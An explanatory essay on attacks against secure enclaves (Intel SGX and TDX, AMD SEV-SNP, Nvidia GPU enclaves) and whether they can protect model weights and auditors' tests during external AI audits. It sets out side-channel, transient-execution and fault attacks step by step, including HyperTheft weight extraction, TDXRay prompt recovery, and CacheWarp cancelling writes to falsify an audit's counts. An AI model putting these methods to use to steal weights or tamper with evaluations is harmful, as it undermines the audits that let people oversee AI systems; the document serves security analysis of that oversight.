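# Attacks on secure enclaves, and whether AI developers can trust enclaves with model weights during audits

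## What an enclave promises a developer and an auditor

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a protected region of a computer. The rest of the machine, including the operating system, should not be able to read or alter its memory, and in principle neither should the company that runs the hardware. Intel, AMD and Nvidia build enclaves into their server chips, mainly for cloud customers who do not want the cloud company to see their data. AI researchers have proposed that an outside auditor could also use an enclave to examine a company's model without ever holding a copy of it. But security researchers keep breaking enclaves, and a developer can cite their papers as a reason to refuse such an audit.

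The proposal addresses a standoff in which the developer will not give the auditor the model's weights and the auditor will not give the developer its tests. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. An auditor who can only send prompts sees only the model's answers. With white-box access, the auditor can compute with the model's internals. It can read the activations (the intermediate values on the way to an answer) or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further to see what behavior the safety training suppresses. The auditor withholds its tests because a developer who has them can train on them, on purpose or by accident, and because tests on subjects like cyberattacks can themselves contain dangerous material.

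*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the mutual privacy problem using sets. P_M is what the model's owner keeps private and R_M is what the owner requires, while P_E and R_E are the same for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M. The second overlap arises because the developer wants assurance that the auditor stays within agreed bounds. The easy way to get that assurance is to watch the audit, which reveals the auditor's questions even though the developer has no real need to read them.

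Outside evaluators commonly work through an API, an interface to servers that the developer runs, so the developer can see every prompt. Some developers offer not to retain the data, though Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. Sending the weights to the auditor would protect the tests but expose the model to the auditor. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received unencrypted frontier weights so that a benchmark could stay secret. An enclave would let both sides put their secrets in a place that neither can look into, and a few evaluations have already run this way.

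### One session, from boot to result

The audit involves a developer, an auditor and a host. Here, the host is a cloud company that controls the hardware and the system software, including the hypervisor, the program that divides one computer into several virtual machines.

Before the audit, the developer and the auditor agree on a program that loads the weights, runs the tests and releases certain results. The reference design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) keeps all secrets out of this program and gives its source code to every party. Reading the source is not enough if only one party compiles it, so the design also calls for a reproducible build (anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file, bit for bit) or another way to match the binary to the source. The design covers ordinary use of a model but not fine-tuning or interpretability research,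 so a white-box audit needs a more permissive program, which means more code to read.

The session then runs as follows.

1. Boot and measurement. The host starts the enclave. Each layer of software hashes the next one before it hands over control, and the resulting record of hashes is the measurement. Both parties rely on the chip, and on the maker's firmware, to record what really loads. They also rely on their own reading of the code, because the measurement describes the software at launch. If the agreed software leaves a remote login open, Trask and colleagues point out, an administrator can log in and change the code after the hash has gone out.

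2. The quote. The enclave makes a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and sends each party a quote. It contains the measurement, the public key and a random number that the recipient chose, under the signature of an attestation key. Certificates connect that key to a secret that the maker put into the chip at the factory. When a GPU takes part, its own signed report goes along with the processor's quote. Both parties now rely on the chip's secrets staying secret and on the maker's care with its certification keys. (Researchers have extracted such keys and forged quotes with them.)

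3. The check. Each party examines the quote for itself. The signature has to lead back to the maker. The random number has to be the one the party sent, or somebody may be passing off an old quote. The measurement has to equal the value from the party's own build, and the firmware must be no older than a version the party accepts. Intel's certificates settle only whether the quote comes from a genuine Intel platform. In Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, a review by Google with Intel's help, the judgement on the rest stays with the customer, even a customer who pays somebody else to do the checking.

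4. Key release. The developer has stored the weights in encrypted form, perhaps on the host's own disks, and keeps the key on a key server. The server checks the enclave's quote, encrypts the key with the public key inside it, and sends the result. Only the enclave has the private key that opens it. The developer relies on the key server to reject bad quotes, and on whoever administers that server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a key server in the cloud company's hands undoes the arrangement, because the company could bypass the access policy and decrypt the weights itself. Until this step the developer has risked nothing. The auditor takes the equivalent step when it uploads its tests.

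5. Computation. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the tests. Against the host, both parties rely on the hardware's isolation. Against each other they rely on the audit program, and here there is a complication: the developer's inference code and the auditor's scoring code may be trade secrets too. Trask and colleagues let each side black out portions of its code on condition that the hidden portions call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network.

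6. Egress. The program releases what the parties agreed on, for instance an aggregate score, and the host shuts the enclave down. The developer relies entirely on the program's rules about output. The hardware enforces isolation and has no way to distinguish a harmless score from an activation that helps somebody reconstruct the model.

### The four products

Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions) protects a single program. The enclave excludes operating-system code, according to *Efficiently Hardening SGX Enclaves against Memory Access Pattern Attacks* (2022), and programmers have to adapt their software to it. Early versions offered 128 MB of protected memory (*Performance Analysis of Scientific Computing Workloads on Trusted Execution Environments*, 2020), which is far too little for a large model. SGX still matters to an AI audit because Intel's newer product depends on it for attestation.

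That newer product is Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), which protects a whole virtual machine. Ordinary software runs inside such a confidential virtual machine with little or no change. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes the two parts of TDX: processors with the necessary features, and the TDX Module, Intel-signed software that the hypervisor must go through to manage the protected machine. An SGX enclave signs the TDX machine's quotes, so a break in SGX can also affect TDX.

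AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization, Secure Nested Paging) also protects a whole virtual machine. AMD developed it in stages, listed in its *SEV-SNP Overview*. SEV encrypted the machine's memory, SEV-ES added the processor's registers, and SEV-SNP, available on server chips since 2021, added integrity protection. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) notes that SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor as fully untrusted and that Azure, AWS and Google Cloud all offer it. AMD's own slides make a slightly narrower claim, that it protects against a malicious hypervisor "in specific ways".

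Nvidia's GPU confidential computing, introduced with the Hopper generation that includes the H100, extends the enclave to the chip that runs the AI model. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, explain that the GPU must be paired with an Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine. The Nvidia driver inside that machine negotiates session keys with the GPU, and these keys protect traffic on the PCIe link between the two chips. The GPU also has an identity key, from which it derives the key that signs its attestation report. To compute with the weights, the GPU must hold them in plaintext. Somebody who breaks into the virtual machine also gets past the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine holds the weights before the GPU does and has full rights to configure the GPU. Attacks on Intel and AMD processors therefore matter even for a model that runs on Nvidia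 hardware.

### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the enclave's promise to hold. It is called "trusted" because users have no choice but to rely on it. For an audit on a confidential virtual machine, it includes the processor and its firmware, the operating-system kernel inside the enclave, the software that starts the audit program, and the program itself. If the audit uses a GPU, it also includes the GPU's chip, firmware and drivers. A vulnerability in any one of these components can be enough to break the promise.

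If the source is public, the parties can rebuild and inspect the upper layers, but they have to trust the lowest ones without inspecting them. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because anyone who relies on the maker's signature already trusts the maker, and because the closed firmware is identical for every customer, so a host cannot use it to target one victim. This argument addresses sabotage aimed at a particular developer, but not an accidental bug that every customer shares. The amount of code the parties must trust also grows. Swidowski and colleagues count 34,862 lines that Intel added to the TDX module between versions 1.0 and 1.5, largely so that a cloud company can move a running enclave from one machine to another. MCHECK, a component that checks the platform's configuration, is closed and undocumented, and even these reviewers, who worked with Intel, did not get its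 source.

Trusting an enclave can mean trusting the chip's maker with a secret key. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), an Intel paper that first appeared in 2021, mentions that Intel keeps a copy of a root key stored in each processor's fuses and uses it to issue the chip's certificate.

### How the memory encryption works, and what it gave up

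The processor can protect data inside its own package, but most of an enclave's data is stored in separate memory modules and travels there over a bus exposed to anyone with physical access to the motherboard. So the processor encrypts data before sending it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back.

Intel's server SGX, TDX and AMD's SEV all use a method named AES-XTS, which engineers first designed for disks. AES is a standard cipher that turns a 16-byte block into another 16-byte block under a secret key. XTS uses two keys, as *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) sets out. One key turns the memory address into a number T, the tweak. The other encrypts the data P after the processor has mixed in the tweak:

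C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here E is AES encryption under the data key and ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or. Because T depends on the address, the same data at two addresses gives two different ciphertexts. Nothing in the formula changes with time, so the encryption is deterministic, and the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext each time it is written. Someone watching the bus cannot read the data directly, but can see when it returns to an earlier value and can start a dictionary of ciphertexts whose contents they know or guess.

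The first SGX, on laptop and desktop chips, avoided this with a version number that goes up at every write:

C = P ⊕ E(address, version)

Version numbers make identical data look different each time, and they also help with integrity and freshness. Integrity means that the processor notices when someone has altered memory. It comes from a message authentication code, a short keyed checksum stored next to each line of data. Freshness means that memory returns the latest value written, not an older one. A checksum alone cannot provide freshness, because an attacker can record an old value with its checksum and later put both back, a gap that *SecScale* (2024) describes. For example, if the audit program counts the results it has released and stops at a limit, an attacker could return the count to an earlier value by restoring an old line and its checksum.

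To get freshness, the processor must also protect the version numbers, which sit in ordinary memory. SGX arranged them in a tree in which each level is used to verify the one below, with the top stored inside the chip. Each access to protected memory may then need several more to check the tree. Johnson and colleagues say that one more level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that protected memory grew from 512 MB on client chips to 1 TB on server chips, roughly 2,000 times. By that rule, the tree would need four more levels. Customers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves, and Intel decided that the extra traffic and storage were too great, so it removed the tree. AMD's SEV could cover all of a machine's memory from the start, and AES-XTS gives it no freshness either.

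The tree had also stopped a software attack in which two addresses lead to the same physical memory cell and the attacker reaches protected data through the unguarded one. Intel replaced that protection with a marker bit on each line of memory and a check at boot. Johnson and colleagues therefore claim that server SGX keeps confidentiality, integrity and freshness against software attacks. Their comparison lists neither integrity nor freshness against hardware attacks, and it lists confidentiality only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data. TDX is somewhat better protected. *TME-Box* (2024) describes a checksum that Intel added to the encryption engine for TDX, which restores integrity but not freshness, and the encryption is still deterministic.

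Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company could not recover the plaintext even if it physically inspected the memory. This is true if someone steals a memory module, but not if they leave a probe on the memory bus and monitor it over time.

### What the makers include and exclude

The chip makers assume roughly the same threats. Intel's TDX is meant to protect an enclave's secrets even from an adversary who controls the hypervisor, the operating system, the BIOS and every other virtual machine on the computer. Intel does not promise availability, since a host can always refuse to run the enclave. The host can therefore stop an auditor's test, but it should not be able to falsify one.

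Enclaves promise only partial protection against side channels, which leak information through timing or memory traffic. AMD's threat table, in the copy on Rust Digger, lists no protection against spying through the processor's cache, page tables or performance counters. In *TDXRay* (2026), its reply to one such attack, Intel says software inside the enclave can prevent the leak if it follows Intel's guidance. In an audit, whoever writes the audit program and the model's inference code would then be responsible for preventing it.

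Intel and AMD exclude attackers with tools on the memory bus from their threat models. Researchers have carried out such attacks on both companies' machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces no mitigation because the attack lies outside the published threat model, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD answered TEE.fail in the same way. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), refers back to the company's earlier exclusion. Nvidia's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes a host that taps and manipulates the PCIe link between processor and GPU, even though the same host is out of scope at the memory bus a few centimetres away. It excludes opening the chip package to probe the memory inside.

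*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. The makers are right on the narrow question of what they promised, since Intel published its limits in 2021 and AMD (2020) labelled every feature in its white paper a goal, not a guarantee. But buyers have heard stronger claims. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide by the research institute RAND, repeats a company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which neither Intel nor AMD would endorse. Chuang and colleagues attribute the problem to how customers use server enclaves, which rely on the data centre's operator for physical security even though many customers adopt them to avoid trusting that operator.

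An AI audit can fall into the same gap. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to break the promise. The design is meant to hold against the host's software, but a host willing to put a probe on the memory bus needs no help from Intel or AMD. So it matters who can open the machine. If it is in the auditor's building, the developer has to trust the auditor's staff with the weights. If it is in the developer's building, the weights stay there, and the auditor has to worry about its tests and whether the quote is real.

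## Side channels: what the host's software can observe

The host cannot read an enclave's memory, but it controls when the enclave runs, where its memory is placed, and how fast the processor runs. The host's programs also share the processor's caches with the enclave. A side channel leaks a secret through effects of the computation that the host can observe. Suppose a program computes the output f(s, p) from a secret s and a public input p, and the host observes a trace T(s, p) while the program runs. The program has a side channel if two secrets s₁ and s₂ can give the same output, f(s₁, p) = f(s₂, p), but traces T(s₁, p) and T(s₂, p) that the host can tell apart.

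A side channel can leak a secret even when the cipher is sound and the software is correct. The program gives the right answer, but the host works out the secret from how long the program took or which memory it touched. Breaking a cipher means reading encrypted data without the key, and none of the attacks in this section break AES. A software bug makes a program do something its author did not intend, such as write past the end of a buffer. The distinction between bugs and side channels matters because chip makers fix bugs in their chips but leave users to defend against most side channels, as *Obelix* (2025) notes.

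All the attacks below require control of the host's software, usually the hypervisor, but nobody has to open the machine. In an audit, the attacker could be the cloud company, one of its administrators, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. If the developer hosts the audit, it also has this control and could use it against the auditor's tests.

### Page faults and single-stepping

A computer divides memory into pages, typically of 4,096 bytes. If the host makes a page unavailable, the enclave stops with a page fault as soon as it tries to use that page, and the host learns which page it was. By making pages available and unavailable in turn, the host can list the pages in the order the program used them and tell from the list which functions ran. Researchers demonstrated this attack on SGX soon after its release.

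The host can learn more by setting a timer that interrupts the enclave after every instruction, a technique called single-stepping. Combined with page faults, single-stepping lets the host count the instructions between two known points in a program. If one branch takes 178 instructions and the other takes 230, the count reveals which branch ran, and therefore whatever secret determined the choice.

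As a defence, Intel's TDX Module handles every interrupt before the hypervisor does. It checks whether the machine has moved far enough through its code to have executed at least two instructions, or whether the processor's clock counter has advanced by at least 4,096 ticks. If neither is true, the module treats the interrupt as an attack and runs a random number of further instructions, from 1 to 32, before it returns control to the hypervisor.

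*TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) demonstrates two ways around this defence. The first relies on the host's control of the processor core's speed, which doesn't affect the rate of the clock counter. When the researchers lowered the core's speed from 2,800 MHz to 800 MHz, entering the machine, executing one instruction and leaving again took more than 4,096 ticks, so the check passed and the defence never started. Over 1.26 million instructions, they never executed two in a single step. In 0.8% of cases no instruction ran, but they could detect those cases.

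The second technique, StumbleStepping, works while the defence is running. The TDX Module executes its random instructions one at a time, and each time it accesses the data structure that holds the machine's registers. An attacker's program on another core counts these accesses by monitoring the cache.

Wilke and colleagues used both techniques to steal signing keys. Each signature in ECDSA, a common signature scheme, needs a fresh random number called a nonce. If attackers know the first few bits of the nonce for enough signatures, they can calculate the private key. OpenSSL and wolfSSL, two widely used cryptographic libraries, generated nonces with a loop whose number of repetitions depended on those first bits. With single-stepping, the researchers recovered an OpenSSL key after 170,000 signatures, in about 94 minutes. With StumbleStepping, they recovered a wolfSSL key after 700,000 signatures,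 in 56 minutes.

These are real keys from real libraries, but the researchers made the attack easier. Their own program requested the signatures and supplied the library's location in memory. They also picked elliptic curves on which the leak is large, and they never recovered a key from a similar leak on a 384-bit curve. An audit enclave that signs a handful of messages per session would produce far too few signatures for this attack.

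In its 2024 security announcement on *TDXDown*, Intel rated the single-stepping flaw 2.5 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale. It fixed the flaw in version 1.5.06 of the TDX Module. Intel also pointed out, fairly, that the libraries had weaknesses of their own. It considers StumbleStepping outside the scope of the defence and told the researchers that it would not add a countermeasure to the module.

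In August 2025, less than a year after the correction, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues single-stepped TDX again in *TDXploit*. They ran a protected machine of their own on the same computer and used it to recover the internal state of Intel's defence, which let them predict and even steer what the defence would do. More than 99.99% of their steps were accurate, a higher rate than they achieved without the defence. They also found a processor instruction that lets the host observe which parts of a protected machine's memory are in the cache, and used it to recover an AES key after 8,986 encryptions. The AES software they attacked was of an old style that looks values up in tables, whereas modern processors have built-in AES instructions that need no tables.

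TDXploit takes 3.7 milliseconds for each step, so stepping through the roughly three billion instructions a core can execute in one second would take more than four months. An attacker therefore uses page faults to find the few hundred instructions that handle a secret and steps through only those.

TDXRay, which researchers from UC San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google published in 2026, tracks which parts of memory a TDX machine uses, without single-stepping. Intel prevents the host from reading or changing the machine's page tables directly, but the TDX Module still lets the host block a page for a while, because ordinary management of virtual machines requires it. TDXRay blocks a page, waits for the fault, checks which 64-byte pieces of the page the machine has used, and unblocks the page. The researchers tested it on a recent server chip, the Xeon 6736P, with version 2.0 of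 the TDX Module. The attack doesn't require the protected machine to be modified or to cooperate.

TDXRay recovered the prompts that people sent to a language model. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces and looks each one up in a vocabulary. The memory address it reads depends on the piece, so the host can reconstruct the prompt from the addresses. A single trace was enough to do this, and a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk describes the result as a word-for-word reconstruction. In an audit, the prompts are the auditor's secret tests. Tokenizers normally run on the main processor even when the model runs on a GPU, so moving the model to a protected GPU does not close this channel. The published attack recovers nothing about the weights.

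The other two products are also vulnerable. *SGX-Step*, an open-source tool for single-stepping SGX enclaves, was so effective that Intel worked with the researchers behind it to develop a countermeasure called AEX-Notify. AEX-Notify lets the enclave run some of its own code after each interrupt, which makes single-stepping unreliable. According to *Obelix*, it is not available on some older processors. *AEX-NStep* (2025) then demonstrated two ways to count an enclave's instructions even with AEX-Notify switched on, by collecting statistics over many imprecise steps.

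AMD's design is harder to defend. *SEV-Step* (2023), which presents a single-stepping tool for AMD's enclaves, notes that SEV has no trusted layer between the hypervisor and the virtual machine where a defence like Intel's could run. Wilke's later dissertation confirms that SEV-SNP is open to single-stepping. Two years after *SEV-Step*, *Obelix* still reported no known proposals for an SEV countermeasure.

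### Transient execution

To save time, a processor starts running instructions before it has checked whether they are allowed. If the check fails, it discards the results, but data that the instructions fetched can stay in the cache. A transient-execution attack makes the processor use a secret in an instruction that it will later discard, then recovers the secret using the cache as a side channel. These attacks depend on a hardware flaw that briefly makes forbidden data available to the attacker's instruction.

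Foreshadow, from 2018, is the case that did the most damage to SGX. SGX encrypts data in memory, but the processor's innermost cache holds it in plaintext, since the processor has to compute with it. The attack went roughly like this:

1. The attacker, who controls the operating system, brings the enclave's data into the innermost cache and marks its page as absent.
2. The attacker's program tries to read the data. The processor will refuse, but before the refusal takes effect it has passed one byte from the cache to the next instruction.
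3. That instruction uses the byte, which has 256 possible values, to choose one of 256 locations in the attacker's own memory and reads it.
4. The processor discards everything. The attacker times a read of all 256 locations, and the fast one gives the value of the byte.

By repeating this, an attacker could read whatever SGX protected on that machine, even if the program inside the enclave contained no mistakes. The researchers used the attack on Intel's quoting enclave, which signs quotes, and extracted its attestation key. With that key they could sign a quote for an enclave that did not exist. A developer that relied on such a quote would have sent its weights to an unprotected computer.

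Intel responded to Foreshadow with processor updates that clear the innermost cache when an enclave stops running, and it renewed the attestation keys. Later processors fix the flaw in hardware, and Foreshadow does not work on current server chips. But similar flaws have appeared in other parts of the processor. The timeline from Unmitigated Risk lists ZombieLoad and RIDL in 2019 and Downfall in 2023, all against SGX. Intel had to update its processors each time. TDX shares this risk because it relies on an SGX quoting enclave.

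### Ciphertext that repeats

Because the memory encryption is deterministic, anyone who sees the ciphertext can tell when a program writes the same value to the same address twice in a row. On AMD's SEV, the host's software could read that ciphertext.

The host can steal a key by watching whether a variable's ciphertext changes. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop that copies the bits of a key, one at a time, into the same variable. The ciphertext changes whenever a new bit differs from the previous one and otherwise stays the same, so an attacker who guesses the first bit can work out the others. The observations contain hardly any noise because the host reads memory directly rather than measuring tiny differences in time.

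CipherLeaks (2021) introduced the attack. When an SEV virtual machine pauses, the processor saves its registers to encrypted memory. With control of only the hypervisor, the researchers paused the machine at chosen moments, compared the encrypted registers from one pause to the next, and recovered RSA and ECDSA keys from OpenSSL. A 2022 paper found the same leak in the rest of the machine's memory, so protecting the saved registers alone could not solve the problem.

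TDX has prevented this from the start by returning a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext when host software tries to read a TDX machine's memory. AMD added a similar protection later, with the fifth generation of its EPYC server chips. Its Ciphertext Hiding feature returns a constant value to the host. Earlier EPYC chips lack the feature and remain exposed. The host has to switch it on, but AMD's attestation report records whether it is active, so a developer can require it before releasing the key. Both companies' measures stop only software, not a probe on the memory bus.

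### Performance counters

Processors count events such as branches taken or instructions completed so programmers can find out why their software is slow. On AMD's SEV-SNP machines, many of these counters kept counting while a protected virtual machine ran, and the hypervisor could read them.

CounterSEVeillance, made public in October 2024, describes an attack in which the hypervisor single-steps a protected machine and reads the performance counters after every instruction. The difference between two readings shows what kind of instruction ran and, for a branch, which way it went. The researchers recovered a complete 4,096-bit RSA key from one signing operation in under eight minutes. TDXdown's attacks needed hundreds of thousands of signatures to recover much shorter keys. The comparison shows how much more an attacker can learn from the counters when the victim's code branches on its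 key.

AMD responded that it planned to offer a feature that protects the counters from this kind of monitoring, starting with its Zen 5 generation, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Zen 5 also has Ciphertext Hiding. The first SEV-SNP servers use Zen 3, so it matters which AMD machine an auditor or developer accepts.

### Constant-time code

Programmers can prevent many of these leaks by writing constant-time code, which follows the same path and accesses the same addresses in the same order whatever the secret is. The trace T then no longer depends on s, and the host learns nothing from page faults, instruction counts, cache accesses and branch counters that it could not have read in the source code.

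Constant-time code is difficult to write. wolfSSL's arithmetic was supposed to be constant-time in its default build, but Wilke and colleagues still found their leak there, in a division. Constant-time code also doesn't stop every attack, although they write that it defeats "all known side-channel attacks". CipherLeaks took keys from constant-time code on SEV, where the host can also see whether a value has changed, which constant-time code does not hide. Nor would constant-time code have stopped Foreshadow, which read the secret itself. Obelix tries to address both access patterns and repeated ciphertext by disguising which code and data a program uses and ensuring that identical values do not encrypt identically.

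Neural networks are mostly constant-time already, because they multiply large matrices in an order that is the same for any set of weights. One exception is the activation function, a simple non-linear step that the network applies to each intermediate sum between multiplications. Some software computes this step differently for large and small numbers, so the host can tell from the memory accesses which range the sum fell into, and the sum depends on the weights.

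*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack that recovers weights from networks in SGX in this way. It needs fewer runs of the model than earlier query-based attacks, which took around 100 runs per weight on simple networks. The paper also reports that such activation functions are widespread in popular machine-learning software, sometimes because of the underlying mathematical libraries. Developers can deal with this leak themselves by choosing activation functions that always follow the same path, provided that somebody also checks the libraries.

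### HyperTheft and the weights of a model

HyperTheft is the attack that a developer is most likely to cite, because its title refers to stealing model weights from enclaves. It uses the ciphertext channel on AMD SEV. The attacker observes the ciphertexts of the network's intermediate results but never sees a weight directly, because the enclave loads the weights before the attack starts and does not write them again. Two floating-point results are rarely identical by chance, but non-linear steps make identical results common. ReLU, a popular activation function, turns every negative number into zero, and each repeated zero at the same address gives a repeated ciphertext. The attacker records a 1 each time the ciphertext repeats and a 0 each time it changes.

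Yuan and colleagues train a second network, a hyper-network, to take this record as input and output a set of weights, because calculating millions of weights directly from the record would be hopeless. They train it on small models of their own, for which they know both the record and the task. In the experiments, this training took 30 rounds of 15 minutes each on one consumer graphics card. From the record of a single run of an unknown victim model, the hyper-network then generates weights for a surrogate, a different model that should behave like the victim.

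HyperTheft recovers the victim model's behavior but not its weights. Yuan and colleagues tested it on 17 victims, nearly all of them image classifiers, with well-known designs such as LeNet, ResNet and the Vision Transformer (ViT). Most of the tasks had two possible answers, and the hardest had ten. According to the abstract, the surrogates consistently reached 77% to 97% accuracy. The victims scored between 90% and 98%. In one of the ten-answer tests, however, the basic surrogate reached only 68% to 73%. A vote among 21 surrogates was needed to raise that to between 91% and 94%, though all 21 could come from the same recorded runs.

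The surrogate also reduces the number of queries needed to copy the victim fully. An attacker who has suitable images and can query the victim normally needs at least 80% as many queries as there are examples in the victim's training set. With HyperTheft's weights as a starting point, the attacker needed only about 15%.

The experiment has less hardware evidence behind it than the title suggests. For every model except ViT, the researchers simulated the recording because the tool they needed, SEV-Step, did not yet work with the SEV-SNP firmware of the time. They found that simulated and real recordings matched for the programs on which they could compare the two, and that the attack still worked when they discarded 63 of every 64 memory writes. For ViT they used the existing CipherLeaks tool, but they considered the model too large to fit in an enclave, so they put only its self-attention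 layers inside and treated the rest as public. They also gave the surrogate the same structure as the hidden layers.

A follow-up paper, *CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used the same channel to recover a network's inputs. This fits with TDXRay, since the data sent to a model is often an easier target than the model itself. In an audit, that again puts the auditor's tests at risk.

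HyperTheft as published would not work on a frontier model in a GPU enclave, mainly because it monitors the main processor as it writes intermediate results to its memory. A GPU with confidential computing keeps those results in its own memory, which the host's software has no permission to read, even as ciphertext. Other leaks may exist there, such as timing between GPUs, but they would require a different attack.

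Language models also perform a different kind of task. HyperTheft handles ten possible answers by building ten separate surrogates, each of which recognises one answer. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of word pieces at every step, and each choice depends on everything before it. The surrogates for the image tasks had five or eight layers, while GPT-3, from 2020, already had 175 billion weights. Yuan and colleagues tested no language models. A score on ten classes of photographs is very weak evidence that the method can be scaled up, though somebody may find a way.

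HyperTheft applies more directly to systems that divide a model between an enclave on the main processor and an unprotected GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls this the mainstream approach, because protected GPUs are still hard to get. An audit built this way on an older AMD server would expose the layers on the processor to the same channel. A developer can avoid this by requiring Intel TDX or an AMD chip with Ciphertext Hiding. Yuan and colleagues also suggest adding a little random noise to the intermediate results before the enclave writes them to memory, so that identical values rarely occur. Networks tolerate such small errors well.

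The key that decrypts the weights is a more promising target for these attacks. The enclave's main processor handles it before the GPU receives anything, and the key is only a few hundred bits long. CipherLeaks and TDXdown recovered keys of about that length.

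## Faults and firmware flaws: what the host's software can alter

A host that can change a value inside the enclave, or make an instruction give the wrong answer, can falsify the audit, whereas a host that can only observe the enclave may learn a secret but can't change the result. For example, the program could report 3 dangerous answers when the model gave 300. The quote would still be genuine, because the change comes after the measurement. This is mainly a risk for the auditor, especially if the developer runs the machine, but it is also a risk for the developer, because an error in a computation can reveal a secret.

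The RSA signature scheme is the standard example. An RSA key depends on two secret primes, p and q, whose product N is public. To save time, many programs compute a signature separately modulo p and modulo q, then combine the two results into one signature S. Suppose an attacker causes an error in the part for p and leaves the part for q alone. The faulty signature Ŝ has the same remainder as S when divided by q, but a different remainder when divided by p. So q divides S − Ŝ and p does not, and the greatest common divisor of S − Ŝ and N is q:

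gcd(S − Ŝ, N) = q

The attacker needs one correct and one faulty signature of the same message. With toy primes p = 5 and q = 11, N is 55. If the correct signature is 27 and the faulty one is 38, they differ by 11, and the greatest common divisor of 11 and 55 is 11, which is q.

### Voltage faults in SGX

A processor needs more voltage to run faster. To save power, chips run close to the lowest voltage that works at their current speed, and Intel's Core processors let privileged software adjust the voltage through an undocumented register. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used that register to attack SGX. They fixed the processor's speed, lowered the voltage just before the enclave started, and restored it afterwards. They searched a millivolt at a time for a drop large enough to cause faults but not large enough to crash the machine. The drops that worked ranged from 100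 to 260 millivolts, depending on the chip, its speed and its temperature.

At these voltages, the processor still added correctly but sometimes made errors in multiplication. A test program that multiplied the same two numbers repeatedly until the answer changed should have run forever, but it stopped. SGX's memory encryption and integrity checks could not catch the error because it occurred inside the processor, which then encrypted the wrong answer as it would a correct one.

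Murdock and colleagues used such errors to recover complete RSA and AES keys from enclaves. They also attacked code that had no bugs. Programs often use multiplication to calculate where a list item is stored in memory, so a wrong product can send the program to the wrong address, including one in memory that the attacker controls outside the enclave.

Intel's December 2019 updates for Plundervolt (CVE-2019-11157) locked the voltage to its default setting (The Hacker News, 2019). Murdock and colleagues doubted that this addressed the root cause, since other power-management features might allow similar faults. They also noted that the voltage regulator is a separate chip on the motherboard and appears to accept commands without authentication. Other researchers later attacked the regulator's connection directly, and Intel's update did not stop them, although they needed physical access. The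 SGX chips in the original experiments were all Core models for laptops and desktops, so Plundervolt itself poses little risk to an audit in a data centre.

### Dropped memory writes in SEV-SNP

CacheWarp attacks AMD's enclaves in a similar way, but doesn't depend on voltage or temperature. When a program changes a value, the processor first writes the new value to its cache and copies it to memory later. The INVD instruction empties the cache without copying anything, so memory keeps the old value. AMD's processors normally replace INVD with a safer instruction that copies first, but the hypervisor can switch this off.

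Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues (2024), in *CacheWarp*, describe how a hypervisor can cancel a chosen write:

1. It pauses the virtual machine just after the write.
2. It forces the rest of the changed data out of the cache and into memory, because losing everything would crash the machine.
3. It runs INVD, which destroys the one change left in the cache.
4. It resumes the machine, which continues with the old value.

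The attack breaks freshness without anyone touching the memory modules. In one test, the researchers had a protected machine repeatedly add 1 to a number, and they erased some of the additions. An audit program that counts a model's dangerous answers also adds 1 to a number each time.

The researchers also used CacheWarp to log in to a protected machine without its password. OpenSSH, the usual program for remote logins on Linux, fetches the stored hash of the password, hashes whatever the visitor typed, and compares the two. Each time a program calls a function, it writes to memory the point where it should continue afterwards. The attacker cancels that write for the hashing step, so the program returns to the point where it had just fetched the stored hash. It then saves the hash of the visitor's input as if it were the correct one, and the comparison succeeds. The attack worked in all 10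 attempts and took less than 10 seconds each time.

A third exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The Linux tool sudo writes the user's ID number into memory that initially contains zero, which is the administrator's number, so the attacker only has to cancel the write to become administrator. Zhang and colleagues succeeded in 99 of 100 runs. An attacker who did this in an audit enclave could read the weights and change the scores.

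The experiments on SEV-SNP itself were narrower. The login and sudo exploits ran on a second-generation EPYC server, which supports only the older SEV-ES. Zhang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that these exploits would also work on SEV-SNP because the underlying flaw is the same. On an up-to-date SEV-SNP machine, they demonstrated the theft of an RSA key. They made 100 attempts at random moments, each taking less than two seconds. Of these, 28 produced a usable faulty signature and one crashed the machine.

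An audit program needs neither OpenSSH nor sudo, and leaving them out removes these two routes, but the host can still cancel other writes. Zhang and colleagues built a compiler that checks after every write that the new value has reached memory. The protected test programs, built without the usual optimisations, ran about 190 times slower.

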